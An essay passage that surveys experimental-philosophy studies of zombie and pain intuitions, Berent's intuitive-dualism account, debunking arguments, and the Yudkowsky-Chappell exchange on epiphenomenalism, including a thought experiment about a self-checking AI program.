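This conclusion is too strong. People who already think pain is more than brain activity may rate the science as incomplete for that reason. Díaz tested whether attention to one's feelings explained the link and found that it didn't. But he measured that attention with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which are weak evidence of how well someone knows what pain is like. His studies show that most people accept a reduction of pain when a researcher describes one confidently,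 so the intuition is less widespread than philosophers often suppose.

People may also differ in what they mean by consciousness. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and other people whether a robot could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers denied both, but other people tended to deny only that it could feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people have no single concept covering everything that feels like something. Critics reply that "seeing red" can mean detecting red, which a camera can do. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended this research across cultures and again concluded that the philosophers' concept is not widespread. Irvine thinks there is still very little evidence either way, and that we should take seriously the possibility that some people lack the intuition.

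### Does the word "zombie" matter?

Lay people may have weak intuitions about pain and still find zombies conceivable. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, tested whether the word "zombie" makes them easier to conceive. Film zombies have lifeless faces and no inner experience. Philosophers can stipulate that their zombies look and act like us, but the word's associations may still influence people who accept the stipulation.

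Participants imagined that scientists scan a person, brain included, and make an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read that the copy was a "zombie", and half that it was a "duplicate". They then rated how much they agreed with statements about what the copy would be like.

Fischer and Sytsma looked at the 188 people who accepted that the copy had the same body and behaviour as the original. These are the shares who denied that it would be conscious, for four ways of putting the question:

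| Statement that participants rejected | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32% | 20% |
| It would have an inner life, with feelings | 40% | 20% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31% | 16% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31% | 22% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, and many participants seem not to have understood that statement. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies among lay people, and that most lay people can't conceive of zombies at all.

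The effect of the word is a good reason to avoid it in experiments. The further claim about conceivability is weaker, because participants imagined scientists making the copy in our own future. Chalmers thinks that such a copy would be conscious, since he believes that laws of nature tie experience to the brain. A participant may have said that the copy would be conscious because she expected it to be, without finding any contradiction in the alternative. In a pilot study, Fischer and Sytsma asked people directly what was conceivable, but the answers were too confused to use. A quarter of the participants either called the case both contradictory and conceivable or denied that it was either.

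Philosophers usually understand the question of whether zombies are conceivable. Fischer and Sytsma cite a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014. In it, 16% thought zombies inconceivable, 36% thought them conceivable but not possible, and 23% thought them possible. The shares had hardly changed when Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020. So most of the philosophers who find zombies conceivable don't accept Chalmers's conclusion that they are possible.

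Agreement among so many experts is weaker evidence than it would be if their intuitions were independent, because they have similar brains and similar concepts. If a feature of human thinking misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the others, and asking more of them will add almost nothing. Suppose people have the intuition 90% of the time when a property is irreducible and 50% of the time when it isn't, so that one person's intuition multiplies the odds of irreducibility by 1.8. By contrast, ten independent intuitions would multiply the odds by 1.8^10, or about 357, and someone who started out 10% confident should end up almost 98% confident.

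Fischer and Sytsma doubt the survey for another reason. The question used the word "zombie", and related work suggests that philosophers, too, are prone to being misled by the associations of familiar words. Even if this is right, it doesn't affect arguments that don't use zombies, such as Cutter's argument about the pink lump.

### Are people natural dualists?

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks the intuition comes from something deeper than a word. When experimenters ask which of a person's traits might survive the death of the body, people tend to choose mental traits, especially knowledge and beliefs. People also think knowledge and beliefs are the traits that an exact replica of someone's body would be least likely to have. Psychologists call this tendency to treat the mind as separate from the body "intuitive dualism", and they have found it in children as well as adults and in small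 societies as well as Western ones.

Berent (2023), in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, offers a psychological explanation of why Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, seems to gain something important when she first sees red. According to Berent, people think of seeing as bodily and of knowledge as less physical, and they also think that a person's deepest nature lies in her body. So seeing red seems to change Mary in a way that learning more facts about colour would not.

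Berent reasons that if dualists are right, Mary's experience should seem important because it seems non-physical. Berent's own account predicts that it seems important because it seems physical. In five experiments, participants judged whether various experiences would transform a person and whether those experiences would show up in a brain scan. They judged an experience transformative only if it seemed anchored in the body.

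The result is weak evidence against Chalmers. He also expects experiences to show up in a brain scan, because he thinks brain activity and experience always go together. Berent acknowledges that the prediction about what ordinary people would say goes beyond anything Chalmers claimed.

Intuitive dualism also seems to be strongest about different mental states than the philosophers' intuition is. People find it easiest to separate knowledge and beliefs from the body. They think of sensations as more bodily, which fits Díaz's finding that most people accept that pain is brain activity. Philosophers, however, find sensations hardest to reduce, and knowledge and beliefs easiest to explain by what a brain does. If intuitive dualism produced the philosophers' intuition, we would expect that intuition to be strongest about belief.

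Intuitive dualism could still explain why people can imagine a body without a mind. In *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!* (2024), Berent applies this explanation to zombies but concedes that the zombie case alone can't settle whether dualism is true, because we would expect the same intuition whether dualism is true or people are merely inclined to believe it.

### Explaining the intuition away

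In 2018 Chalmers gave the name "meta-problem of consciousness" to the problem of explaining why we think consciousness poses a hard problem. People say and write that pain is more than brain activity, and neuroscientists should in principle be able to explain this behaviour. A complete explanation would describe the brain processes that lead people to say such things, and it might not need to mention experience.

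Some philosophers hope that such an explanation would discredit the intuition. Their argument, which philosophers call a debunking argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. The process that makes pain seem irreducible does not depend on whether pain is irreducible.
2. So people would have the intuition whether or not it was true.
3. An intuition that people would have whether or not it was true is no evidence that it is true.

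In line 3, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a successful debunking argument would return us to the probability we assigned before considering the intuition. Someone who thought irreducibility 10% likely beforehand should still think it 10% likely, and someone who had other grounds for dualism could keep them.

Explaining the intuition without mentioning irreducibility is not enough to establish line 1. A calculator's circuits explain why it displays 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, and we can describe those circuits without mentioning numbers. The display is still a reliable guide to the sum, because an engineer designed the circuits to match arithmetic. The debunker also has to show that nothing has made our intuitions about pain match the truth.

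Natural selection is unlikely to have made our intuitions about irreducibility reliable. An animal benefits from noticing that it is injured, but it would gain nothing from knowing whether its pain is a brain state or something that a law of nature ties to that state, since it would behave the same in both cases. A dualist can reply that we know numbers have no parents because we understand what numbers are, not because selection taught us, and that perhaps we know pain is irreducible because we understand what pain is. Papineau and Stoljar question whether we understand pain well enough to know that.

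Epiphenomenalists, dualists who think experience has no effect on the physical world, have a more serious problem, because they have to accept that everything people say about consciousness can be explained without mentioning consciousness. In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers described his zombie twin, who spends his life writing about the mysteries of experience and is wrong about them. Whatever explains the twin's writing also explains Chalmers's. He called this "at once delightful and disturbing".

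### Yudkowsky and Chappell

Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) and finds the view absurd. Chappell defended it, and Yudkowsky answered him the next day in *Zombie Responses*.

Yudkowsky considers what it proves to see no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, and compares looking for one to solving a type of logical puzzle that is notoriously hard. Suppose that if Ann comes to a party then Bob comes, that if Bob comes then Cara comes, and that if Cara comes then Ann stays away. These statements are consistent, since everyone might stay at home. Adding that Ann comes creates a contradiction, which takes a moment to notice. Three guests give only eight possible guest lists to check, but 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

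Chappell agreed that failing to see a contradiction shows only that something is apparently conceivable. But he complained that Yudkowsky had not found a contradiction either, and had only pointed out that the zombie world is strange, as many possible worlds are.

Chappell's complaint is fair, but failing to find a contradiction is good evidence that there is none only if we would be likely to find one. Suppose, again for illustration, that we start out thinking a contradiction as likely as not. If a search like ours would find four out of five contradictions, and it finds none, we should be about 83% confident that there is none. If it would find one in a hundred, our confidence should barely rise above 50%. Nobody knows what fraction we would find when the description covers every particle in a human body.

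Yudkowsky then tried to say what the contradiction is. When he attends to his own awareness, he soon thinks "I am aware", and he can say it aloud. His awareness certainly seems to cause the words. He takes "consciousness" to refer to whatever makes him say such things. A zombie world contains every physical cause of his words, so if his awareness is one of those causes, the zombie world contains consciousness after all. He thinks this is very probably true, but regards it as an empirical claim, like the claim that water is H2O.

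This argument doesn't show that the idea of a zombie contains a contradiction that reasoning alone could find. It resembles the identity physicalist's view, and Kripke's reply applies to it: whatever feels like pain is pain, whether or not it makes anyone say so. Yudkowsky's better point is that the epiphenomenalist has to suppose that experience exists, that something else makes people talk about it, and that a law of nature makes their talk correct. Chappell said that such a law is no more miraculous than any other. Yudkowsky replied that it is still an extra assumption, which makes the theory less probable.

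### A reasoner that checks its own parts

Yudkowsky's other argument comes from thinking about how to design an AI program that can inspect and improve itself. Suppose the program finds that one of its parts writes "there is milk in the fridge" to memory every morning, whether or not there is any. The program should repair that part, even on a morning when there happens to be milk.

Suppose the program finds a part that writes "I have experiences that make no difference to anything physical". The program can work out that the part would write the same thing in a zombie world, where the sentence would be false, so it should stop relying on that part. Yudkowsky argues that, on Chalmers's theory, the physical system that writes Chalmers's books is like this part. It reaches its conclusion, he says, for reasons unrelated to whether the conclusion is true, and it is right only because of a separate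 law.

In his reply to Chappell, Yudkowsky added the missing assumption that the program must judge its parts one at a time. Otherwise it could excuse any fault. If it found a part that computed 2 + 2 as 5, it could reason that the part is broken but, by luck, right that 2 + 2 is 5.

The argument concludes too quickly that a belief is unreliable if the fact it is about did not cause it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm even though the storm does not cause it to fall, because low air pressure causes both. If a brain state causes both an experience and the belief that we are having it, the belief could be just as reliable. A zombie world has different laws, so it would be no more relevant to the belief's reliability than a world where low pressure brings sunshine is to the barometer's. But we trust barometers because we can look outside and see the storm. Nobody can check beliefs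 about experiences against the experiences themselves in this way, because anyone who tries has only more beliefs to go on.

Chalmers, quoted by Yudkowsky, gives a different answer. He says a person's belief that she is seeing red is justified by the experience of red itself, not by how her brain produced the belief. Her zombie twin has no such experience, so the twin's belief is not justified. Yudkowsky objects that Chalmers's zombie twin would have written the same answer in the same book. Chappell sees no problem with this, because a zombie only makes noises and doesn't conclude anything. Yudkowsky replies that one machine could draw a map of Texas and another could check it against the roads, so a purely physical system can get things right or wrong.

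Even if Chalmers is right about seeing red, his answer doesn't extend to the intuition of irreducibility, because we can know that we are in pain without knowing what pain consists of. In the discussion of Funkhouser's paper, the philosopher Philip Goff argued that when he is in agony he knows for certain that he feels *like that*, and that no science could show otherwise. Funkhouser was willing to grant this, but denied that such knowledge tells us the essence of the state. Another philosopher, Justin Fisher, pointed out that we can overlook features even of our own experiences. For example, someone may think the shadows on snow look pure grey until a friend points out that they look bluish, and then feel sure that they had looked bluish all along.

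The self-checking argument is also limited in scope. It doesn't apply to dualists who, like Descartes, think the mind moves the body, because they expect people to talk about experience as a result of having it. Nor does it apply to Russellian monists, who think the properties underlying experience also underlie mass and charge.

### The event and the fact

Chappell's most general objection is to treating an intuition as an event in someone's head. In a later online debate, he distinguished the psychological fact that zombies seem conceivable to him from the fact that they *are* conceivable. Either might be evidence against physicalism, but he relies on the second, which he doesn't infer from the first. If he is right, learning why zombies seem conceivable to him does not by itself weaken his evidence.

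A mathematician who understands Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes believes the theorem because of the proof, not because it seems true to her and what seems true to her usually is. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, similarly denies that philosophers characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence, and concludes that experimental philosophy rests on a false assumption. Ichikawa, in *Who Needs Intuitions?*, agrees that intuitions matter less in philosophy than many people suppose, but points out that some experimental criticisms don't depend on intuitions being central. An experiment can give us reason to doubt a conclusion whatever we based it on.

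Chappell's opponents asked how he knows that zombies are conceivable, if not from how things seem to him. He answered that we can know some facts without inferring them from anything else. One of his defenders compared this to seeing something blue, where we don't infer that we see blue from the fact that we seem to.

Chappell is right that a fact can be evidence even if people would disagree about it. But if zombies are not ideally conceivable, there is no fact that they are, and he only seems to have grasped one. He would have the same impression either way, so he can't use it to tell whether he has grasped a fact. Frankish could claim with equal confidence to have grasped that anti-zombies are conceivable.

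The mathematician is in a better position because others can check each step of her written proof. Even she should lose confidence if she learns that half the people convinced by such a proof have overlooked an error. Chappell has no proof for others to check, and many philosophers who have thought hard about zombies disagree with him. He therefore has to ask how often people who seem to grasp a fact of this kind really do. He still faces a question about the false-alarm rate, which he hoped to avoid by appealing to the fact instead of the event.
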